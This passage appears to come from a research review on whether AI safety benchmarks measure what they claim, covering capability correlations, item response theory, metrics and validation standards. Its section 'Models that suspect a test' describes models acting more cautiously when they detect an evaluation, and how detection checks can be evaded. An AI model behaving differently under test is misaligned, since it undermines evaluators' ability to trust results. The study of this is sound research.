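One objection is that more capable models may be safer in some ways. Better surgeons lose fewer patients, and the link between hospital death rates and surgical skill is no reason to discard those rates. Similarly, a chatbot that knows more medicine should give dangerous advice by mistake less often.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but argue that if a safety property improves with capability anyway, researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve. They also point out that capability increases some risks, as the WMDP results suggest, so a more truthful model isn't necessarily safer overall.

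The advice about researchers' time seems sensible, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are invalid. Someone choosing between two chatbots can reasonably prefer the more truthful one, whatever the reason for the difference. The correlation with capability is a bigger problem for a company that credits its safety work for a better score. To support that claim, the company would need to compare models of equal capability, such as the same model before and after safety training.

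A correlation between benchmark scores and capability also can't show whether the benchmark measures something that capability improves or is just another capability test. Someone has to read the questions to find out. ETHICS tests whether models recognise what people consider wrong, but a model can know that fraud is wrong and still help with it. ETHICS is therefore a doubtful measure of behaviour, and would be even if its scores didn't correlate with capability.

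Later studies broadly support the finding that scores on some safety benchmarks follow capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept 48 after excluding those with saturated scores or formatting problems. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. Tests of refusal were an exception. The results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

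By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to take risky actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and the models' ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of general quality. Safety benchmarks therefore vary in whether they track capability, and their names don't reliably indicate which ones do.

Desai and colleagues found, for example, that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. When a question asks whether Maria or John is strong and the text doesn't say, a biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result in the documents that accompany their models.

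The newest BBQ results may be even harder to interpret, because only the half of the questions with a stated answer still separates the leading models. Scores on that half tracked capability in 2024, so a gap between two leading models there is probably weak evidence about bias, unless someone also checks whether their mistakes follow stereotypes.

### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order, but Desai and colleagues found that they often don't. Among benchmarks of refusal, of bias, and of the ability to recognise unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

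Part of the reason is that a test's format affects the ranking. Tests of racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed with each other more than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks did. A multiple-choice refusal test resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled free-response refusal tests. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

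These correlations may be weak because the benchmarks measure different problems, not because they are badly made. A model could show bias against women in hiring but not in stories about families, for example. If the problems are different, a developer shouldn't report one "bias" score as if it covered both.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the properties that different benchmarks share. They collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks, and had complete data for 134. Their method comes from school and university testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models. The probability of a safe response is:

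P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 88% when *a* is 2, but only to 62% when *a* is 0.5.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to group benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three together explained 77%.

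| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

A single safety score would therefore hide more than half of the differences between these models. How often a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was, with a correlation of 0.01.

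Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were closely correlated, at 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between excessive refusal and unsafe responses in 21 models.

The studies measured slightly different things. Al Hasan and Biswas looked at whether responses contained unsafe content, which a model can leave out without refusing to answer. But the two newer studies covered many more models, and they suggest that a high score on a refusal benchmark often comes partly from general caution, although individual models can avoid the trade-off.

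The names of the three factors are less reliable than the numbers. The "contextual harm" factor groups AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, although AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests and would be expected to group with HarmBench. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect that shared method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries and say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

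### Two different models, one HarmBench score

Even one benchmark can mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes results from 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. It focuses on HarmBench because that was the only one of four refusal tests in HELM Safety that still separated the models well. About half of the items are direct requests, a quarter put the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

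Suppose a safety benchmark has 400 items, of which 100 ask for copyrighted text and 300 are dangerous requests. Model A refuses every dangerous request but reproduces copyrighted text whenever asked. Model B never reproduces copyrighted text but helps with 100 of the dangerous requests. Both models score 75%, although most people would consider B much more dangerous.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether one underlying property could explain the responses by hiding a fifth of them and predicting those from the rest. A model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items predicted the hidden responses better than any single-ability model, reducing the prediction error (log-loss) from 0.322 to 0.258. Copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it.

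With the copyright items removed, using separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still improved predictions, but only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278. The remaining items may measure something close enough to a single property for many purposes.

The mixture also affected comparisons between companies. On 13 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability had different chances of passing. When Stewart and colleagues compared models within each type of item, only one item still showed a difference. This result doesn't rule out real differences between the companies, partly because the sample included just 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

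### Ten items can reproduce a ranking

Many items in a typical safety benchmark add almost nothing to the ranking of models. In the theory that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the information from one item is *a*²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing the item and *a* is how well the item discriminates between models. An item that a model has a 50% chance of passing gives about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating item that it has a 99% chance of passing (0.25*a*² compared with about 0.01*a*²).

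A computer can choose each test item based on the model's previous responses, as some school examinations do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that rankings from about ten items chosen this way had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

They also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. On models that weren't used to select the items, the correlations with the full rankings were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 did almost as well for refusal strictness (0.90) and contextual harm (0.87), so much of the saving doesn't depend on careful selection, but they did worse for truthfulness (0.67).

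Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues got similar results with six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). On AIR-Bench, fewer than ten of the 5,694 prompts were enough for a correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking.

Large benchmarks still have uses. Ten items can't show how a model handles each of 44 topics, or reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand requests. Someone also has to run many models on the full benchmark before a computer can choose the best items for a shorter test. But if the aim is only to rank models on a familiar kind of refusal, another few thousand prompts are unlikely to change the ranking much. Any doubts about what a benchmark measures also apply to a short test that reproduces its ranking.

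### Agent benchmarks disagree even more

For AI agents, the choice of benchmark can change which model looks safest. Li, whose catalogue covers 40 agent benchmarks, compared how four of them ranked 12 models. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, while four random rankings would average about 0.25. The four benchmarks cover different risks, so strong agreement was unlikely, but none of the scores could be used as a measure of "agent safety" in general.

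Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among three agent benchmarks across 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. The same model was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, in which models read records of agents' actions and identify the unsafe ones.

AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A small model like Llama-3.1-8B might therefore score well partly because it attempts harmful tasks and fails, rather than refusing them. That is reassuring about the small model, but a more capable model that attempted the same tasks would be dangerous.

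Small samples can make such comparisons misleading. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Li's sample of 12 models is also small, so the exact degree of disagreement there is uncertain too.

In one encouraging result, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, after adjusting for general knowledge. This is some evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to help with harmful requests, but the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97) and the result only compares two tests. None of these studies checked whether models with better scores caused less harm among real users, which is the evidence a regulator or buyer would most want.

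### How likely, and how bad?

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, but most safety benchmarks measure neither. In a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 81% test only risks that researchers already understood, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity grades.

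Their suggested correction for likelihood, described earlier for self-harm and hate, weights failures by prevalence, or how often people make such requests:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench and prevalence from the WildChat conversations. The last column gives the figures Yu and colleagues reported.

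| Topic | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency | Printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

The printed figures for violence and sexual content don't match the formula. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, or one query in 650. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, or one in 110. Swapping the two printed figures would bring both much closer to these values, so they may be in the wrong rows. Correcting the figures reverses their order and makes sexual content the most frequent failure.

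By this estimate, failures on sexual content are about 800 times as common as failures on self-harm. Which is the bigger problem also depends on severity. If a failure on self-harm is on average a thousand times as bad as one on sexual content, self-harm is the more serious risk. Nobody has established that ratio, and people would disagree about it.

Severity is easier to estimate for harms where courts award damages, such as copyright infringement, than for harms with no comparable damages figures, such as bad advice to a suicidal teenager. Yu and colleagues estimated a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo. They multiplied a 0.6% failure rate by the share of relevant queries (1%), the chance of legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591, which gives about $14,000. The estimate is very rough, partly because they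 used the frequency of all jailbreak attempts instead of only those involving copyright.

Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "good" level 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate could help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but the 12.5% rate is more relevant to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

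### One name for different measurements

Comparing scores is harder still when different benchmarks use the same name for different measurements. Solanke gives the example of "safety score", which in the benchmark NESSiE refers to whether a model withholds information it was told not to reveal. In MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted score for medical safety. A model could consistently score 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other, because keeping a secret and giving sound medical answers are different abilities.

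Solanke found similar clashes for names such as "accuracy" and "attack success rate" but didn't count them systematically, so it is unclear how often they mislead people.

Even a metric with a standard definition can be a bad choice for a particular test. R-Judge reports an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

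F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 score is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this program scored higher than five of 21 models, even though those five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

The choice of metric affected whether R-Judge looked like a capability test. For the same responses, the correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 0.76 using F1 but only 0.16 using the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless.

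### What if experts disagree about harm?

All of these scores depend on somebody's judgment of what is harmful. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark makers and found two views of disagreement between raters. Some, including the mental health researcher, saw it as an obstacle to overcome, while others thought it reflected real differences in people's values. One said that safety is subjective because, for example, different stereotypes matter in different cultures.

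Raters of the same benchmark can disagree both because the instructions are unclear and because their judgments differ. Suppose ten of twenty raters label a request in Refuse-200 as harmful. If the instructions never said whether fiction counts, clearer instructions may resolve the disagreement. But if the raters understood the request in the same way and their labels differed by nationality, more training would only teach some of them to give the answer the researchers prefer. It would be more informative to report the model's score under each group's labels.

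Benchmark makers often require a minimum level of agreement among annotators and drop borderline items. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the cases where a model's judgment matters most. The remaining items are likely to be easier, which may be one reason safety benchmarks saturate.

One interviewee stressed that high agreement among annotators isn't enough to make a benchmark valid either. XSTest's annotators could have agreed on every refusal label without showing that refusals make anyone safer.

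### Models that suspect a test

Even a benchmark with good items, reliable labels and a sensible metric could mislead if models behave differently when tested. Models can probably recognise benchmarks like Refuse-200 easily, since few real users open a conversation with a blunt request for bomb-making instructions.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model identifies the situation as a likely test, even though this won't necessarily change its behaviour.

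Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this kind of change from the responses alone. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then ran part of HarmBench. In some runs, they told the models to be cautious only on their weakest topic or after a trigger phrase. The models responded in odd patterns, such as refusing requests that similar models usually accept and accepting requests that those models usually refuse. A statistical check for such patterns caught at least 90% of these runs, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models.

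The check caught only 35% of runs in which a model was cautious about everything, because the results looked like those of an ordinary but stricter model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94%. But these models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to evade detection might be much harder to catch. The comparison also needs results from a time when the model was behaving normally, which its developer may not have if the model treats almost every run as a possible test.

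## What validation standards are proposed, and are they followed?

Most proposed standards for validating AI benchmarks borrow from psychology, where validation is an old problem because nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly. Psychologists divide the question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure into smaller questions, which can have different answers.

### Four kinds of evidence

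Content validity is how well the items cover every important part of what is being measured. The Refuse-200 team could show its ten topics to specialists in fraud, weapons and child protection and ask what is missing. It could also compare its requests with a sample of real conversations. It would probably find that it had no requests in other languages, and none where a user reaches a harmful goal through a series of innocent questions. The team could then add the missing items or make narrower claims about what the benchmark measures.

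For convergent evidence, the team would check whether Refuse-200 agrees with other tests of the same property. It could run its dozen models on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which rank models very similarly. But three sets of blunt English requests might agree because they share weaknesses. Agreement with a very different test, such as skilled people spending an hour trying to get harmful help, would be more convincing.

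Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not simply reflect a different trait. For Refuse-200, the most likely such traits are general ability and excessive caution, so the team could also run MMLU to measure ability and the safe prompts from XSTest to measure caution. If the models that refuse most of Refuse-200 also refuse most of the safe prompts, the Refuse-200 score partly measures caution.

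Predictive evidence links the score to something that happens later, outside the test. Ideally, the team would check whether models with high refusal rates gave real users harmful help less often over the next six months. Companies hold most of the records needed, and a dozen models would be too few for a precise estimate. If the correlation across 12 models were 0.6, its 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 0.87. With 50 models, it would run from 0.39 to 0.75.

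### What 445 papers offered

To find out how often authors provide evidence like this, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then excluded another 77 and answered a long questionnaire about each of the remaining 445.

According to the reviewers, 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term had several competing definitions or no clear one.

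The 53.4% figure is a lenient count, because the reviewers recorded whether a paper assessed its own benchmark's validity, and a paper could qualify by arguing that its tasks resembled real work. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which is needed for convergent evidence.

Predictive evidence was much rarer. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but their appendix shows that most of these papers presented benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting. An example would be checking whether models that do well on medical exam questions are also better at supporting doctors.

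However, authors rarely made claims that went beyond their own definitions. The reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18.

Some of these figures are shaky. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with this formula:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the share of papers on which the two reviewers gave the same answer, and *k* is the number of possible answers. A κ of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The average κ over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate. κ was 0.305 for whether the authors assessed validity and 0.317 for whether a definition was contested. The reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its subject at all, but because this was a yes-or-no question,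 κ was only 0.07.

Safety is also only a small part of the review. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the set, or about 36 papers, and the search left out preprints and tests that companies released without peer review. Safety benchmarks could well do worse than average, because Bean and colleagues often found contested definitions in alignment.

### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. The right-hand column applies them to Refuse-200.

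| Recommendation | What the Refuse-200 team might do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say whether the test is about refusing or about causing no harm, and what it leaves out |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that models aren't passing because they misunderstood the request |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample requests from real conversations |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare scores on recycled items with scores on the original benchmark |
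| Prepare for contamination | Keep some requests private |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report margins of error and describe the human raters |
| Analyse the errors | Read the harmful responses and look for a shared cause, such as slang |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why refusing single requests matters in real use |

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. None of its problems are private and its creators did no error analysis, but they still consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They are more doubtful that its score measures logical reasoning.

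### Who else has proposed standards?

A year earlier, Reuel and colleagues had drawn up 46 good practices for *BetterBench*, covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement. They scored 24 benchmarks on these practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce. Because the list covers so much, a benchmark with excellent documentation and working code could score well even if its authors knew little about whether it measured harm.

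In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should think more about what they are measuring before they write test items. They separate four levels: the broad concept with all its competing meanings, an explicit definition, the test, and the resulting scores. The Refuse-200 team went almost directly from the broad concept of harm to 200 requests. If the team had written down a definition first, lawyers, doctors or the people at risk could have objected to it without understanding the code.

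All three proposals are mainly for people who make benchmarks, while official guidance has concentrated on people who run them. NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it advises evaluators to state what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the test. Many safety questions are both subjective and changing, and the draft describes automated benchmarks as less useful for tasks of either kind. It considers them best suited to structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable over time.

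Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. In early December 2026, NIST listed no final version among its AI centre's updates, but the list seems to omit the original draft too, so this isn't conclusive. NIST has kept producing other drafts, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. SI stands for superintelligence, and uplift studies measure how much more people can do with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. Such a study could show whether a model's answers on Refuse-200 would help anyone do harm.

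In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, completed its own guidance at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators. It advises them to inspect a benchmark's items where they can, and to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. But it excludes refusal tests and tests of how models tend to behave, so it doesn't cover Refuse-200 or much of what safety benchmarks measure.

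### Does any law require valid tests?

The European Union has the clearest requirement. Its AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it isn't caused by a faulty test procedure, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test.

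Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the Act. The duty applies to a developer's own evaluations, so nobody has to validate Refuse-200 before publishing it. A developer could also meet the requirement using only private tests.

| Standard | Main demand | Who would check | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | Good practice from design to retirement | Authors, or anyone who scores the benchmark | No |
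| Bean and colleagues | A justified link between the test and the claim | Authors, in a published checklist | No |
| Wallach and colleagues | An explicit definition before the test | Nobody in particular | No |
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | A stated purpose, a suitable benchmark and honest error margins | The evaluator | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A benchmark that suits the objective, with checked scoring | The evaluator | No |
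| EU code of practice | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | The EU's AI Office | Companies that sign it |

In four of the six rows, the people who would check the test are mostly those who made or ran it, and in a fifth row no one in particular would check it. Conference reviewers could provide an outside check, but NeurIPS's 2026 rules ask authors to state their claims and assumptions without requiring evidence for them.

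### Can anyone put a number on validity?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a statistical method that starts from the factor model psychologists use for human abilities, which treats each test score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. But larger language models do better at almost everything, so the main ability the factor model finds in them is largely a stand-in for size.

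Computer scientists have a separate method, which predicts scores from a model's size or from its results on other benchmarks. That method ignores measurement error, so it can mistake the quirks of particular benchmarks for real abilities. Kearns combines the two in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. In simplified form:

Ability = effect of size + everything else that affects ability

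Score = weight × ability + measurement error

A benchmark with a large weight and a small error is a good indicator of the ability. If the error is large, the score mostly reflects something other than the ability.

Kearns tried this on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The new statistical model fitted the data better than the psychologists' version, after allowing for complexity, and no longer produced one dominant factor that tracked the language models' size. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' version.

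Applying the method to Refuse-200 would require many models' scores on several refusal tests, along with each model's size, which companies often keep secret for their leading models. A large weight would show that Refuse-200 measures whatever the other refusal tests measure, after allowing for size. That would be useful convergent evidence, but all of the tests could still be poor indicators of harm.

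NIST's AI 800-3 report addresses the narrower problem of error margins. NIST tested a family of statistical models on results from 22 language models and three capability benchmarks, and found that the statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Better error margins would improve many benchmark papers, but they don't show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

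### Do checklists change what people do?

There is little evidence on whether evaluators follow the proposed standards. The review by Bean and colleagues stops at 2024, the year *BetterBench* came out, so it works better as a baseline for later comparison. Their own checklist has had some influence on officials. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites their paper and repeats several items almost word for word, but that doesn't mean evaluators follow them.

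Very few NeurIPS authors filled in the optional fields when describing their datasets, which is the closest evidence of how authors respond to voluntary standards. A voluntary validity checklist might be filled in about as rarely, especially as its questions take more work to answer.

Repeating part of the review on about 200 benchmark papers from 2026 would take little effort and would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in statistical testing from 16% to 26%. A rise wouldn't prove that checklists caused it, since reviewers and funders have also been asking for more rigour. The questions about definitions and validity would need clearer wording first, because otherwise the answers might change only because different people did the review.

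### Box-ticking, cost and delay

The Refuse-200 team could write a plausible sentence beside every item on the checklist in an afternoon. The benchmark would then look validated, although nobody had learned anything new about it. Corporate Compliance Insights similarly warns about another NIST draft that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence.

Bean and colleagues recommend using the checklist early, while it can still affect the design, and publishing the answers with a reason for every skipped item. This would help readers who study the answers, but it would do less to stop authors from giving careless ones. Authors would find it harder to bluff if they had to report a result that could have counted against their benchmark. For example, if Refuse-200's paper had to include the correlation between the benchmark's scores and refusals of safe prompts, readers could see how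 far the benchmark rewarded caution.

Cost is a more serious objection for small teams. Some of the recommended steps are almost free, such as reporting a margin of error or keeping 50 requests private, but predictive evidence is expensive. Suppose the team tests 12 models with 50 half-hour conversations each, and two people spend 15 minutes each rating every conversation. That takes 300 hours of conversation and 300 hours of rating, which would cost £12,000 at £20 an hour. Testing 50 models, which would give a reasonably precise correlation, would cost £50,000.

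Requiring such a study for every new benchmark would shut out many of the institutions that have contributed a single dataset. It would be fairer to require only as much evidence as each claim needs. After a few cheap checks, the team could publish Refuse-200 as a test of blunt English requests. A regulator or company that wanted to use the score to approve a product would have to pay for the larger study or find someone else to pay for it.

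Validation also takes time, and the models tested may be obsolete when it ends. Standards are slow to develop too. The NIST draft was already ten months old in early December. But a validation study is about the test, so its findings can outlast the models used in it, though not indefinitely. A link between refusal rates and harm that held for older models might disappear if newer ones detect the test and behave differently. Authors could publish a benchmark at once, label it provisional, and add evidence as it arrives, although the record on maintenance suggests that many would never return to it.

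### Standards from above or from use?

Li and colleagues doubt that a standard designed in advance can work well for safety. They argue that a shared benchmark assumes a shared understanding of harm, but people in different communities disagree about what is harmful, and real uses keep changing. A team that follows a careful procedure exactly may still test the wrong thing because it never learns what happens after release.

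Li and colleagues propose a "bricolage" approach. Evaluators can start with a rigorous theory, but should keep revising the test in light of red-teaming, user logs and complaints from a particular setting. A chatbot for teenagers and one for chemists would gradually end up with different tests. Li and colleagues would also keep public benchmarks, which they see as complementary to companies' internal ones.

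Their criticism is strongest against a fixed list of approved items and weaker against standards of evidence, because learning how a test relates to real use is part of validation. The separate definition that Wallach and colleagues recommend might even make revision easier, since a team could see whether it had changed its idea of harm or only its prompts.

NIST's AI 200-2 draft, from August 2026, also allows local tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital and a bank could follow the same stages and end up with different test items.

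Tests built this way are harder to compare, and the user logs that make them more relevant are usually private. But a company could help validate a public benchmark without publishing its logs. It could run Refuse-200 on each of its models and report how well the scores matched the rate of harmful responses in real conversations.

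## Should the field use fewer, shared safety benchmarks?

A company might help to validate one public benchmark, but no company will do it for hundreds. With fewer benchmarks, each could get more users, more repairs and more scrutiny. This is the usual argument for consolidation, a word that people use for at least four different things. Each would affect Refuse-200 differently:

- **Pooling items:** somebody copies its 200 requests into a larger dataset.
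- **Common software:** somebody rewrites its code so that it runs in the same program as other benchmarks.
- **A common test:** an industry body chooses one test for everyone and probably leaves Refuse-200 out.
- **A common results format:** people run Refuse-200 however they like, but record the scores in a standard way.

Only a common test would require anyone to stop using Refuse-200.

### Pooling old items

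*RedBench* combines 37 existing datasets into one with 29,362 prompts. The original datasets used different categories, so *RedBench* sorts all the prompts by the same 22 risks and 19 subject areas. A user can then see how a model handles one kind of risk, whichever dataset the prompts came from.

This sorting may be more useful than the pooling. De Sá, de Senna and colleagues write in *UnifiedBench* that even AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which they call the three most adopted datasets of adversarial prompts, have incompatible categories. For example, a request for a phishing email might count as fraud in one dataset and cybercrime in another, so a model's "fraud" scores wouldn't be comparable. They built another pooled dataset to address this problem.

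Pooling datasets doesn't fix flaws in their prompts, such as having already leaked into training data. An overall average can also hide where the prompts came from, since a dataset that contributes 5,000 prompts counts fifty times as much as one that contributes 100, unless the team adjusts the weights. RedBench's data and code are publicly available, but nobody seems to have published a count of its users.

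### Running many benchmarks in one program

Kaiyom and colleagues built Stanford's HELM Safety suite because nothing ensured that the major models were given the same safety tests. Stanford runs the tests itself, so it doesn't have to persuade developers to run them.

Developers still rarely report such tests themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for reported results from seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on nine public benchmarks of safety and related properties. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine benchmarks. Almost all the developers reported results on the best-known capability benchmarks.

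Common software makes scores comparable only if people agree on which software to use. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one program and 48.8 in another. HELM, Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness, another popular program, also save results in incompatible formats.

Even rerunning tests in the same program can give different results. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with Stanford's official records. On one benchmark, the two runs used different test items because a change elsewhere in the software had reordered the data. On another, the official records contained empty replies from one model, which scored zero, but the new run produced real answers. These were capability tests, but the same faults could affect a safety test.

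Shared software saves researchers from writing some of the code for each benchmark, but the benchmarks remain separate. The software can also make new benchmarks easier to use. For example, HELM, from the research centre Stanford CRFM, has an Arabic version that includes AraTrust, a safety test with human-written questions for the Arab region.

### One test for the industry

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, is the most developed attempt at a common test. In the process Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe, MLCommons sends a chatbot prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. Several judge models label the responses, and people check a small share of the labels. MLCommons then gives the chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, partly by comparing it with a reference system.

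The working group makes design decisions by consensus, while contractors for MLCommons make most business and infrastructure decisions. Developers may not train a model to refuse questions selectively on the tested topics, or advertise a grade for a system that differs from the tested one. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark for breaking these rules, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations.

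MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also prohibit publishing unofficial results. The ban stops a company from running an easy part of the test and advertising the score. But it makes independent checking harder, because researchers who reran the test and got a different grade would need permission to publish it.

AILuminate did replace one benchmark, its own trial version. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the creators of version 0.5 found problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0. AILuminate's rules require developers to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. Few other safety benchmarks have such a clear procedure for replacing old versions.

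Since then, the single test has grown into several. MLCommons offers the original in English and French and is still developing the Chinese and Hindi versions. It has also released a draft jailbreak test, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, but the results don't name the models, so a buyer can't use them to choose one. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes further work on agents and on models that handle images.

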